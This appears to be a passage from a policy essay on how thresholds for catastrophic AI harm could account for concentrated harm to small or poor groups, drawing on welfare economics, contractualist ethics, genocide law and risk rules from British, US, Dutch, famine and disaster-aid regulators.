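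Even well-chosen weights reflect only one of the ways harm can be concentrated. They depend on how poor the victims are, not on whether they belong to the same group. The loss in case D would have the same weight whether the 100,000 households were scattered across a continent or made up an entire ethnic minority. In case B the weights would change nothing, because the community of 400 lost 40 lives and no money.

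## Is the same number of deaths worse when it falls on one group?

An assessor can give extra weight to a dollar lost by a poor family, but there is no similar formula for lives. In case B, an attack kills 40 people in a community of 400. The best reasons for treating those deaths as worse than 40 deaths scattered across a country are the danger the villagers had to live with and the effect of the deaths on the 360 survivors, neither of which depends on how much a villager's life is worth.

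### The case for a plain count

People who die lose just as much whether the other victims are neighbours or strangers. If each person counts equally, 40 deaths are equally bad wherever they happen. If a regulator gave double weight to deaths in small communities, the 40 deaths in case B would count as 80, more than the 60 scattered deaths in case A. A government that could stop only one of the attacks would then save 40 people and let 60 die. The relatives of the 60 could fairly object that the government had valued some lives above others. Delegates made the same objection to the IPCC's figures in 1995.

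In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal defence of adding up utility across people. He assumed that society should choose between risks as consistently as a rational person would, and that it should prefer any option that gives everyone better prospects. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) explains that these two assumptions force society to judge outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has the same weight, and utility is 1 for a person who lives and 0 for a person who dies, the best policy is the one with the fewest expected deaths.

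Harsanyi also imagined people choosing a policy without knowing who they would turn out to be. In a country of 300 million that includes the village, stopping attack A would raise such a person's chance of survival by 60 in 300 million, and stopping attack B would raise it by 40 in 300 million. Anyone in that position who wanted to live would therefore stop attack A.

This defence assumes that only final outcomes matter, that losses to different people can be added together, and that a death count leaves out nothing important. Critics have challenged all three.

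### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's method ignores how people come to be harmed. Suppose a doctor has two poisoned patients, Ann and Bob, and one dose of antidote. The doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. One patient dies either way, so a count of deaths gives no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance. Before the toss, both patients have the same chance of surviving, even though only one will.

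Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, the numbers being added up should already include it. On this view, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Bob from never having had a chance. This reply preserves Harsanyi's theorem but doesn't support counting only deaths, because the sum now also includes whether people had a fair chance.

Judging fairness by people's prospects before the outcome is known also has a limit. Fleurbaey describes a change in climate that will either help high latitudes and hurt low ones, or do the reverse. Either outcome makes the distribution of wellbeing much worse, but if everyone's expected wellbeing stays the same, the change doesn't count as a harm under a rule based only on individual prospects.

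The same would be true if an attacker picked one of 1,000 similar villages at random and killed a tenth of its people. Every villager would have faced the same small risk, so Diamond's objection would not apply, even though one village was certain to suffer. Fairness in exposure therefore protects groups that are predictably in danger, such as people who live beside a chemical plant, more than groups that are merely unlucky. Keeney (1980), in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, points out that a small group often bears the risk of large projects such as power plants while a different group gets the benefit.

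### How fairness spreads the death toll

Sharing a danger fairly can make a large death toll more likely. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that fairness therefore conflicts with a dislike of catastrophes, even when only two people are at risk.

Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Their risks are (1, 0), and exactly one person dies. Now give each of them a risk of 0.5, and let the risks be independent, so that one person's fate has no effect on the other's:

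chance that nobody dies = 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4

chance that one person dies = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/2

chance that both die = 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4

The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a one-in-four chance of two.

More generally, let Ann's risk be p and Bob's be q, and write D(k) for how bad it is if k people die. With independent risks, the expected badness is

(1 − p − q) × D(0) + (p + q) × D(1) + pq × [D(0) − 2D(1) + D(2)]

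If the total risk, p + q, stays fixed, making the two risks more equal raises only pq, which is largest when p = q. Someone who judges by the death toll will therefore prefer equal risks only if the expression in square brackets is negative, meaning that the second death adds less badness than the first. People who especially dislike large tolls think the second death adds more, so they must prefer to leave all the risk with Ann.

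The conflict depends heavily on the risks being independent. The table includes two other ways to give Ann and Bob equal chances.

| How they face the danger | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one | Chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bears all of it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin decides who dies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent risks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
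| Both live or both die | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coin makes the risks equal without making two deaths possible. A hospital short of medicine can hold such a lottery, but no lottery decides whom an AI-assisted attack will kill. Attackers choose their targets, and a contagious disease can kill many people together, a case closer to the last row.

A threshold of more than 50 deaths can count a danger spread across the whole country as catastrophic while excluding one that falls on the village, even when the expected toll is the same. An attack that is certain to kill 40 villagers and injures nobody else will never meet the threshold. If the same expected toll is spread over 300 million people as equal, independent risks, the number of deaths will vary around 40 and exceed 50 about one time in 20. A 4 percent chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole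 country also has an expected toll of 40, but the disaster would kill twenty times as many people as the threshold figure. Each villager faces a one-in-ten risk of death, compared with one in 7.5 million for each person in the country in the other two cases.

A single threshold is a poor way to express a fear of large disasters, even if that fear is reasonable, as the threshold's defenders could argue. A person with that fear would consider a 6 percent chance of 1,000 deaths worse than 60 certain deaths, although the expected toll is the same. Yet the 60 certain deaths would always cross the threshold, while the other danger would cross it only 6 percent of the time.

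### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Economists call someone catastrophe-averse if they prefer the less variable death toll when two risks have the same expected deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) reviewed experiments in which people made such choices for others. Of the 19 results in their summary, 13 showed the opposite preference, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

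In one of the studies, researchers asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Twenty percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin tested attitudes to concentrated harm more directly. They asked 53 people to imagine an island where 50 northerners and 50 southerners needed a scarce serum. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the northerners would cut their risk to 5 percent and leave the southerners at 15 percent. The expected number of deaths was ten either way, and all but one participant chose equal doses.

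Rheinberger and Treich class this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths slightly less predictable. But the variance of that number, a measure of its spread, is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 without them, so it is very unlikely that the participants were seeking a larger disaster. They also gave almost identical answers when asked which option was fairer, so the result is better evidence that people object to concentrating a danger on one group. It does not show how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid that concentration.

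Other results conflict with these. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a technical note also called *Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an equal, independent risk for everyone in it. Of their 118 participants, 100 accepted the certain death when the group had 100 members. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants chose to share the risk.

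Wording can reverse the answer too. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72 percent of participants preferred a certain result to a gamble when researchers described it as 200 people saved, but 78 percent preferred the gamble when they described the same result as 400 deaths. People also seem to fear large death tolls more from nuclear accidents than from road accidents. All these choices were hypothetical, most participants were American or European, and most of the imagined disasters threatened fewer than 1,000 people. The evidence is too unstable to justify a particular casualty threshold, and it gives little support to the idea that the public wants regulators to focus only on large disasters.

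Fleurbaey argues that people should not be catastrophe-averse in any case. For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. It then averages these levels over all the possible outcomes. Under the square-root curve used earlier to illustrate prioritarianism, if wellbeing is 1 for a living person and 0 for a dead one, an outcome in which one of two people dies has a value of (1/2)² = 0.25. The value is 1 if both live and 0 if both die.

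- One certain death: 0.25
- Independent risks: (1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.25) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.375
- Both live or both die: (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 0.5

The certain death is worst because it always leaves one person much worse off than the other. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid catastrophes no matter what it takes because they fear that catastrophes endanger later generations. If so, he says, an assessor should include those generations in the calculation.

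In a country of 300 million, this ranking would barely favor the villagers. The same formula would rate 40 certain deaths as worse than a 4 percent chance of 1,000 deaths, but by less than two parts in a million. It would also treat 40 deaths in one village exactly like 40 scattered deaths, because the final distribution of wellbeing across the country is the same.

### Complaints, one person at a time

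Contractualists deny that losses to different people can be added together. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is permissible only if it complies with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by comparing people's objections one by one, so many small objections cannot combine to outweigh a large one.

Whether this favours the village depends on what people complain about. If they complain about the outcome, each victim has the same objection, that they will die, so a villager's objection is no stronger than anyone else's. Contractualists even struggle to explain why they should save 60 people instead of 40. Scanlon's answer was that an extra person can break the tie between equal claims, and others have proposed a lottery weighted by numbers. Either answer would favour the 60 scattered people in case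 A over the 40 villagers in case B.

If people complain about the risk they faced beforehand, the villagers have a much stronger complaint. Each can object to a one-in-ten chance of death, while each person in case A can object only to a chance of one in five million. But this version, which philosophers call ex ante contractualism, can lead to far more deaths. Suppose we must choose between a safeguard that would save a particular villager from certain death and one that would remove a one-in-a-million risk from each of 300 million people. The villager has the strongest complaint and so gets priority, although the other safeguard would save 300 lives on average.

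The same contractualist reasoning could undermine catastrophe thresholds altogether, because a small chance of a worldwide disaster gives each person only a small complaint. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies this reasoning to charitable giving and favours the Against Malaria Foundation, which protects people from a common disease, over work on existential risk.

Jussi Suikkanen takes a middle position, counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. This gives contractualists their best argument for judging the village case worse. Forty people die in either case, but only the village has hundreds of others who also live with a one-in-ten risk of death. The argument applies only if the danger lasts long enough for people to live under it, or if someone could have predicted where it would fall.

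Zameska (2025) challenges the principle behind the plain count more directly in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Zameska imagines an agent who must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska thinks a contractualist must destroy the box, because the agent owes a justification to the person facing the gun, who certainly exists, while the box may be empty.

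The view seems to require the same choice even if the box might contain 100 people. Zameska accepts that this looks implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general rule against adding up claims. In any case, the argument distinguishes people who exist from people who may not. Everyone in cases A and B exists, so the argument gives no reason to prioritize the villagers.

Fried (2012) objects more broadly, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid ordinary conduct because almost everything people do imposes some risk on someone. A company could hardly release any AI model if one person's complaint about a remote risk were enough to stop it.

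### When small benefits do not count

Limited aggregation is a compromise between adding up every claim and adding up none. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more help would benefit them and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count and satisfies the group of claims with the largest total.

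In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve proposes that a claim counts only if a person could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, were it their own, without being unacceptably selfish. On this test, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, because people may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia even if a stranger then dies of an illness. No number of headaches can, because people may not do the same to avoid a headache. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9 percent gave this pair of answers.

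When the choice is between deaths, limited aggregation gives the same answer as counting them. Each victim has a relevant claim of roughly equal strength, so 60 claims outweigh 40 wherever the people live. But it can help a small community when the competing interests are trivial. Suppose a model gives each of 300 million users $10 worth of convenience and causes 40 deaths in a village. The convenience is worth $3 billion, and the deaths come to $568 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million each. A test that compared the two totals, as the federal FRONTIER Act's standard might, would allow the release. Limited aggregation would forbid it, because nobody could reasonably put $10 of convenience ahead of a stranger's life.

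Voorhoeve confines this account to decisions in which the results are certain. A company usually knows only that its model may cause deaths. If a villager's claim shrinks with the probability of death, small conveniences may count against a small enough risk after all, as they do when people drive to the shops. The approach would protect the 400 villagers from a grave danger that other people imposed for trivial gains, but it would protect a single hermit for the same reason. It does not make harm to a community worse than equal harm to separate individuals.

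### When the group itself is lost

The law of genocide treats the destruction of a group as a separate wrong. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, genocide means killing or certain other acts by people who intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part". The convention sets no minimum number of victims. In 2004, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the part must be substantial. They considered its absolute size, its size relative to the whole group, and its importance to the group's survival. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, from a community of about 40,000. The judges took into account how the loss of so many men would affect the community's ability to survive.

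The convention only partly supports counting deaths differently. It concerns what the killers intended, so it would not cover an accident that wiped out a people. It also protects only four kinds of group, and an ordinary village may not be one of them. But the judges' reasoning about Srebrenica would also apply to an accident. A community needs enough people to run its school, care for its children and pass on its language. Forty deaths scattered across a country are unlikely to end any of these things, while 40 deaths among 400 people might.

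Grief alone does not show that concentrated deaths are worse. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving, and if they crash, nobody in the family is left to mourn.

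Something similar can happen in a village. Suppose everyone has 20 close relatives and friends. Forty scattered deaths would leave up to 800 people with one loss each. If all 40 deaths were in a village of 400 whose people are close only to one another, the 360 survivors would lose about two people each, or roughly 720 losses in all. Total grief might be slightly smaller, but each survivor would bear more of it.

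Shared institutions are a better reason to consider concentrated deaths worse. The US president and vice-president avoid travelling together because the government needs one of them to survive, even though each would face the same risk on a shared flight as on a separate one. A small community is in the same position if it has only two nurses, or only three elders who still speak its language.

The share of a community that dies matters for large societies too. Rheinberger and Treich quote Sunstein's comparison of a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million American deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein thinks the first danger is much worse, because losing about two-thirds of the population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. If this is partly because the loss would wreck the country's institutions,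 then losing two-thirds of a village could do comparable damage to the society its survivors depend on.

Many philosophers reply that all value lies in the lives of individuals. A language cannot suffer, so on this view its disappearance matters only because of what its speakers, their descendants and other people lose. This is a strong objection to the idea that a group has interests of its own, an idea its leaders might use to stop members from leaving or marrying outsiders. But the survivors in case B are also individuals, and a total of 40 deaths leaves out their losses, such as their school or the people who could care for them. A regulator could count every death equally and record the survivors' losses separately.

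The two views disagree if all 400 people die. An individualist may think the extra harm is smaller than if 40 people had survived, because there are no survivors to lose anything. Someone who values the community for its own sake will think the complete destruction is worse. The individualist can still count the loss to outsiders who would have valued the culture, or the victims' own hopes that it would outlive them. Many of the victims cared about their community's future, and the attack may have defeated a real interest they had in it. It is harder to say how much that adds to the loss of their lives.

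People who accept that groups matter still have to decide which ones. Everyone belongs to many groups, so after almost any disaster an assessor could find one that had lost a large share of its members. The proportion alone can also mislead. When Boa Senior, the last speaker of the Bo language of the Andaman Islands, died in 2010, one natural death eliminated the whole group of speakers. Few people would call that a catastrophe on the scale of a massacre, although an irreplaceable language was lost.

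Asking what the survivors depended on narrows the choice. In a country with three million nurses, the profession could continue without the 60 who were killed, but the community of 400 may be unable to replace the people it lost.

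## How do regulators of other hazards protect small or exposed groups?

Thresholds that depend on where harm falls already exist for air pollution, chemical plants, nuclear power, famine and natural disasters. Some regulators limit the risk to the most exposed person. Others compare the deaths or damage with the population or income of the place affected. Either approach can protect a community of 400 whose losses would be too small to trigger a threshold based on national totals, but regulators usually apply both to a known place, such as the houses around a chemical plant.

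### A limit for each person

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person dies, usually within a year. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts these risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits of the activity. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* uses the same framework for major chemical sites, and Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator used the same two figures in 2020.

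The upper limit is based on the idea that fairness gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Suppose a chemical works exposes each of a hamlet's ten residents to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each year. The expected toll is one death per century, which would hardly affect a national total. But each resident faces ten times the British limit, so the operator would normally have to reduce the danger or stop. If the same expected toll were spread across a city of a million people, each would face an annual risk of only 1 in 100 million.

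This protection disappears if the assessor averages over too many people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from gas use was about 1 in 1.5 million across Great Britain, well inside the broadly acceptable band. But some landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks on gas heating, which put their tenants, often young people, in greater danger. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average risk.

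When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, it compared limiting the total number of cancer cases with limiting each person's risk. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes four approaches the agency had proposed for judging whether a risk was acceptable. One would have accepted any risk that caused no more than one case of cancer a year.

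In a slow version of case B, pollution would give each of 400 villagers a one-in-ten chance of cancer over a 70-year life. That would mean 40 cases in 70 years, or about 0.57 a year, so the village's risk would have been acceptable under that approach. EPA decided that no single measure was enough. It now begins with the "maximum individual risk", the estimated chance of cancer for someone who breathes the highest modelled concentration continuously for 70 years. The benchmark is about 1 in 10,000, and the villagers' risk would be 1,000 times that.

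EPA weighs the benchmark together with the number of cases, how the risk is distributed among the people exposed, and the strength of the evidence, rather than treating it as a rigid limit. In a second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, considering cost and feasibility. Congress built on this approach in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act to require EPA to examine the remaining cancer risk to the "individual most exposed" to a plant's emissions.

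EPA and HSE both use a figure of 1 in 10,000, but EPA applies it to a lifetime and HSE to a single year. Spread over 70 years, EPA's figure is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which makes it 70 times stricter, although EPA counts cases of cancer and HSE counts deaths. HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them.

A limit for the most exposed person has drawbacks. EPA's estimate assumes that someone breathes the worst air near a plant day and night for 70 years. Few people do, so the estimate probably overstates the risk. HSE warns that planning for worst cases can alarm people needlessly and make safety disproportionately expensive. Several plants near one town can also pose a serious combined danger even if each meets the benchmark. EPA can take neighbouring plants into account, but the benchmark does not automatically add up their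 risks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had separate safety goals since 1986 for two groups of people near a nuclear power plant. For an average person within about a mile, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC's staff have translated these goals into yearly risks of about 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

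The early-death goal averages risk over only the small inner circle, so people living farther away can't dilute the risk to the nearest residents. The cancer goal protects them less well because it averages risk over everyone within ten miles. Suppose 10,000 people live in that area, and 400 of them live downwind and each face a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 50,000, ten times the goal. If the other 9,600 face no risk, the average is 1 in 1.25 million and the plant meets the goal. The commission has also told its staff that these are "goals" and not limits, so missing one would not in itself close a plant.

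### Limits on large accidents

A plant beside a city could meet every limit on individual risk and still kill thousands of people in one accident. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people. For a single major industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

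HSE's number is close to California's "more than 50", but HSE attached a frequency to it and explained where it came from. Investigators had studied the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament had discussed their reports, and ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

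To compare accidents of different sizes, engineers draw an FN curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, usually of the form

F(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how quickly it tightens as the number of deaths rises. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −a. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths can be the same for each size of accident. If a is 2, that accident must be 100 times rarer, which reflects a strong aversion to large accidents.

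A line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. It would permit accidents that kill at least ten people once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 500 once in 50,000 years. Dutch planners long used a much stricter guideline for chemical sites, with a slope of −2:

F(N) = 0.001 ÷ N², for ten or more deaths

Under a Dutch guideline, accidents that kill at least ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million. Authorities could allow a higher risk if they justified their decision. A planning law in force since 2024 puts more emphasis on mapped zones that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. The Netherlands has also used a limit on each person's risk of death, set at 1 in a million a year for homes.

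To apply these rules to case B, suppose the 40 deaths came from an accident at a nearby plant and every villager was equally exposed. If the accident happens, each villager has a one-in-ten chance of dying.

| Rule | Highest permitted chance of the accident in a year |
|---|---|
| British individual limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| British societal criterion, extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Dutch individual limit | 1 in 100,000 |
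| Dutch societal guideline | 1 in 1.6 million |

For this village, the societal rule is stricter in both countries, but the individual limit can be stricter for a smaller community. If an accident would kill k of a community's n residents, the British individual limit allows a yearly chance of up to n ÷ (10,000 × k), and the extended societal line allows up to 1 ÷ (100 × k). The two are equal when n is 100, whatever the value of k, so the individual limit protects a community of fewer than 100 people more. The Dutch guideline covers only accidents that kill at least ten people, so it does not protect a settlement of nine.

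Only the individual limits depend on how the harm is distributed. If the 40 victims were scattered at random among 300 million people, the societal rules would give the same result, because N is a total. The individual limits would permit the accident even if it happened every year, since each person's annual risk would be 1 in 7.5 million.

A societal limit that tightens steeply as the death toll rises can leave small communities with less protection. The Dutch guideline permits 100 times as many expected deaths from accidents that kill ten people as from accidents that kill 1,000, and a small community can suffer only the smaller accidents. The conflict Keeney identified between fairness and avoiding catastrophes is one reason to set individual and societal limits separately.

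### Deaths as a share of a population

Governments, UN agencies and aid groups classify hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC. IPC (2025) defines an area as in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. The area can be a village, a town, a city or even a country, according to Arif Husain, the World Food Programme's chief economist, in UN News' *What is famine?*

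The IPC's threshold death rate would mean 60,000 deaths a day in a country of 300 million, but only one death every 12 or 13 days in a community of 400. Case B is an attack, not a famine, but the same arithmetic would suit it well. If the 40 villagers died over three months, the rate would be about 11 per 10,000 a day, more than five times the threshold. Forty deaths spread over 500 days would still reach the threshold. The IPC can therefore add up deaths that happen one at a time, which California's single-incident rule prevents.

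But death rates are unreliable in small groups. Three deaths in a month would put a community of 400 above the threshold. If the normal death rate is 0.2 per 10,000 a day, about two in every 1,000 such communities would have three or more deaths in a given month by chance. The IPC reduces this problem by also requiring evidence of hunger and malnutrition. A proportional trigger for AI would need similar evidence that the deaths had a common cause.

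The result also depends on which area is analysed. Suppose 10,000 displaced people are starving in a district of 100,000 where everyone else has enough to eat. They make up 10 percent of the population, so the district is not in famine, although a separate analysis of their camp might find one. The IPC partly deals with this by also classifying households, which can be in "Catastrophe", the most severe phase, even when their area is not in famine.

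The system's best-known failure is delay. Surveyors need evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths, and war often keeps them out. In June 2021 an IPC analysis estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, were in Catastrophe, but fighting and restrictions on access made it very hard to tell whether famine followed. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning network, explains that analysts can use the label "Famine Likely" when they lack the data for a full classification. This lets them warn people sooner, but they still need some evidence, which a government can make difficult to get by restricting access.

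Researchers also dispute the IPC's death-rate threshold. *Rethinking current famine classification*, a 2026 critique in *The Lancet*, argues that it was meant for rural Africa and does not suit urban, middle-income populations. In Gaza, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day before October 2023, so the rate had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. According to Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses*, the researchers say that mass starvation can be far advanced before it is classified as famine.

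A healthy population would reach a disaster threshold sooner if the threshold were based on the increase over its normal death rate. But if the threshold were the same multiple of the normal rate everywhere, a poor population with a high normal rate would have to lose more people to reach it. A threshold of a fixed number of extra deaths per 10,000 people would avoid this, but only if someone had recorded the normal rate before the crisis.

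### Damage compared with income or population

The EU Solidarity Fund helps governments pay for recovery after disasters. According to the European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024), a disaster is major if direct damage exceeds 0.6 percent of a country's gross national income or €3 billion in 2011 prices, whichever is lower. A country with a national income of €50 billion would qualify if damage exceeded €300 million, which is far below the threshold for Germany.

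A separate regional test protects poor areas within rich countries. Direct damage must usually exceed 1.5 percent of the region's GDP, or 1 percent in the EU's remote "outermost" regions. Three of the six eligible applications that the European Commission received in 2025 were for regional disasters. One of the three followed a cyclone that killed at least 39 people in Mayotte, a poor French territory in the Indian Ocean. The Commission accepted an estimate of €3.6 billion in direct damage.

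When a disaster crosses regional borders, officials average the regions' GDPs, weighting each by the region's share of the damage. Suppose one region has a GDP of €20 billion and suffers 20 percent of the damage, while another has a GDP of €5 billion and suffers 80 percent. The weighted average is €8 billion, so the threshold, 1.5 percent of that average, is €120 million. With a simple average it would be €187.5 million. The European Commission used the weighted method in a 2026 proposal to aid three Romanian regions, whose damage came to 1.8 percent of their weighted average GDP.

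The Fund does not cover theft, but its reasoning can be applied to case D. A loss of $80 million exceeds 1.5 percent of output in any region that produces less than about $5.3 billion a year. If the 100,000 poor households all lived in a region with an output of $1 billion, their losses would equal 8 percent of it, well above the threshold. If they were spread across a large country, their losses might not reach 1.5 percent of output in any region, although each household would have lost the same amount.

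When a governor asks the president to declare a major disaster, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates the cost of public assistance, such as repairs to public facilities, and divides it by the state's population. The eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* gives the original indicator for this per-person cost as $1, adjusted for inflation, and sets a minimum of $1 million in damage. PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026) lists the indicator for disasters from October 1, 2026 as $2.01 per person for a state and $5.03 for a county.

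At $2.01 per resident, the indicator is about $1.2 million for Wyoming and about $79 million for California. If FEMA counted stolen savings, case D's loss would barely qualify in California but would be almost 70 times the amount needed in Wyoming, even though the households would be equally poor in both states.

County thresholds are much lower. FEMA raised the county indicator in its *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* (2025), and it was $4.86 per person for the year to September 2026. At that rate, Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Damage Thresholds by County FY2026* put the threshold for Iron County, which has 6,137 people, at $29,825.82. The indicator helps decide which areas a declaration covers, but passing it does not guarantee that the president will declare a disaster.

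A flood that does $5 million of damage to public property in a California county of that size costs more than $800 per county resident but only about 13 cents per state resident. Commenters raised this kind of problem when FEMA adopted the statewide indicator, according to the Federal Register (1999). FEMA replied that it also considered other factors, including local effects. Its rules still allow it to recommend aid for "extraordinary concentrations of damages" when statewide damage is below the indicator. In those cases, whether a small community gets help depends on officials' judgement.

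The $1 million minimum, which FEMA (2020) acknowledged it had never raised, is another problem for small populations. The $2.01 per-person indicator now comes to more than $1 million in every state, so the minimum matters only in small territories. In American Samoa, which has about 50,000 people, the minimum is about $20 per person, ten times the indicator.

Population also doesn't measure wealth. FEMA takes wealth into account when it considers aid to individuals, for which it has no fixed damage threshold. It looks first at the state's ability to raise money, including local incomes, and at uninsured losses. If the need is still unclear, it considers poverty, unemployment, age and disability among the people affected. Case D's households would have a stronger claim under these factors than wealthy households with the same losses, though nobody could calculate in advance whether they would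 qualify.

Critics disagree about whether the statewide indicator is too low or too high. FEMA did not adjust it for inflation between 1986 and 1999, and in May 2026 a council set up by President Trump recommended correcting for those years. The correction would have raised the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. The council found that 29 percent of the disasters declared from 2012 to 2025 would not have qualified, according to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*. Those disasters averaged about 16 a year and accounted for $113 million in annual federal spending, or roughly $7 million each.

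The higher figure would save federal money and leave states to handle the disasters they can best afford. Most of the disasters it would exclude are small, but some of these do severe damage to one town. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) notes that the president can declare a disaster even when the damage is below the threshold. FEMA's increase to $2.01 in October was only the usual adjustment for inflation.

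### When nobody knows where the harm will fall

An engineer who assesses a chemical plant can count the houses nearby and model where the wind would carry a toxic cloud. An AI developer usually can't predict where harm would fall, because if its model helps someone make a poison, the victims could live anywhere. In that case, a limit on individual risk may offer little protection.

The attacker in the previous section, who picks one of 1,000 similar villages at random and kills a tenth of its people, could strike every year without exceeding the British limit on individual risk. Each villager's yearly risk of being killed would be 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 villages to pick from, each person's risk would be ten times lower, but the number of deaths would be the same.

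Individual limits transfer better to AI when a developer can predict who will be exposed, such as people who depend on a benefits agency that uses the model, users with psychosis, or speakers of a language in which the model gives dangerous medical advice. The developer could estimate the risk to a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure, as EPA does. It would also have to keep that risk from being hidden in an average across all users, as HSE does for gas.

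Applying a risk threshold to frontier AI would require estimating a probability without the long records of leaks, fires and equipment failures that industrial engineers use. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to enforce if reasonable estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

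Proportional triggers require less information because officials apply them after a disaster, when they can count the deaths or damage without estimating how likely the event was. A developer could do the same calculation in advance by estimating what share of a community would die in a given attack scenario. In case B, that share is one in ten wherever the village is. The scenario would still have to be plausible, since people can imagine almost any technology destroying a small village.

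Choosing what to compare the harm with is harder. The famine, Solidarity Fund and FEMA rules all use the population or income of an area, but an online fraud can reach poor households in 20 countries without noticeably damaging any one economy. For case D, it would make more sense to compare each household's $800 loss with its own yearly consumption of $2,000. Banks and payment companies might have some of the necessary records, and the AI developer might have logs of how criminals used its model. Just as famine analysts depend on access to the hungry, a regulator would need the power to obtain those records before it could combine such a test with a plain total.

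## How could an AI threshold take distribution into account?

A legislature that wanted to protect small or poor groups could add a second test for harm to one group, or give extra weight to poorer people's losses. It could cap the risk to the most exposed people, or count grave violations of rights regardless of the number of victims. It could also keep the present threshold and make companies report who would bear the harm. These five designs give different results for cases A to D and need very different amounts of data.

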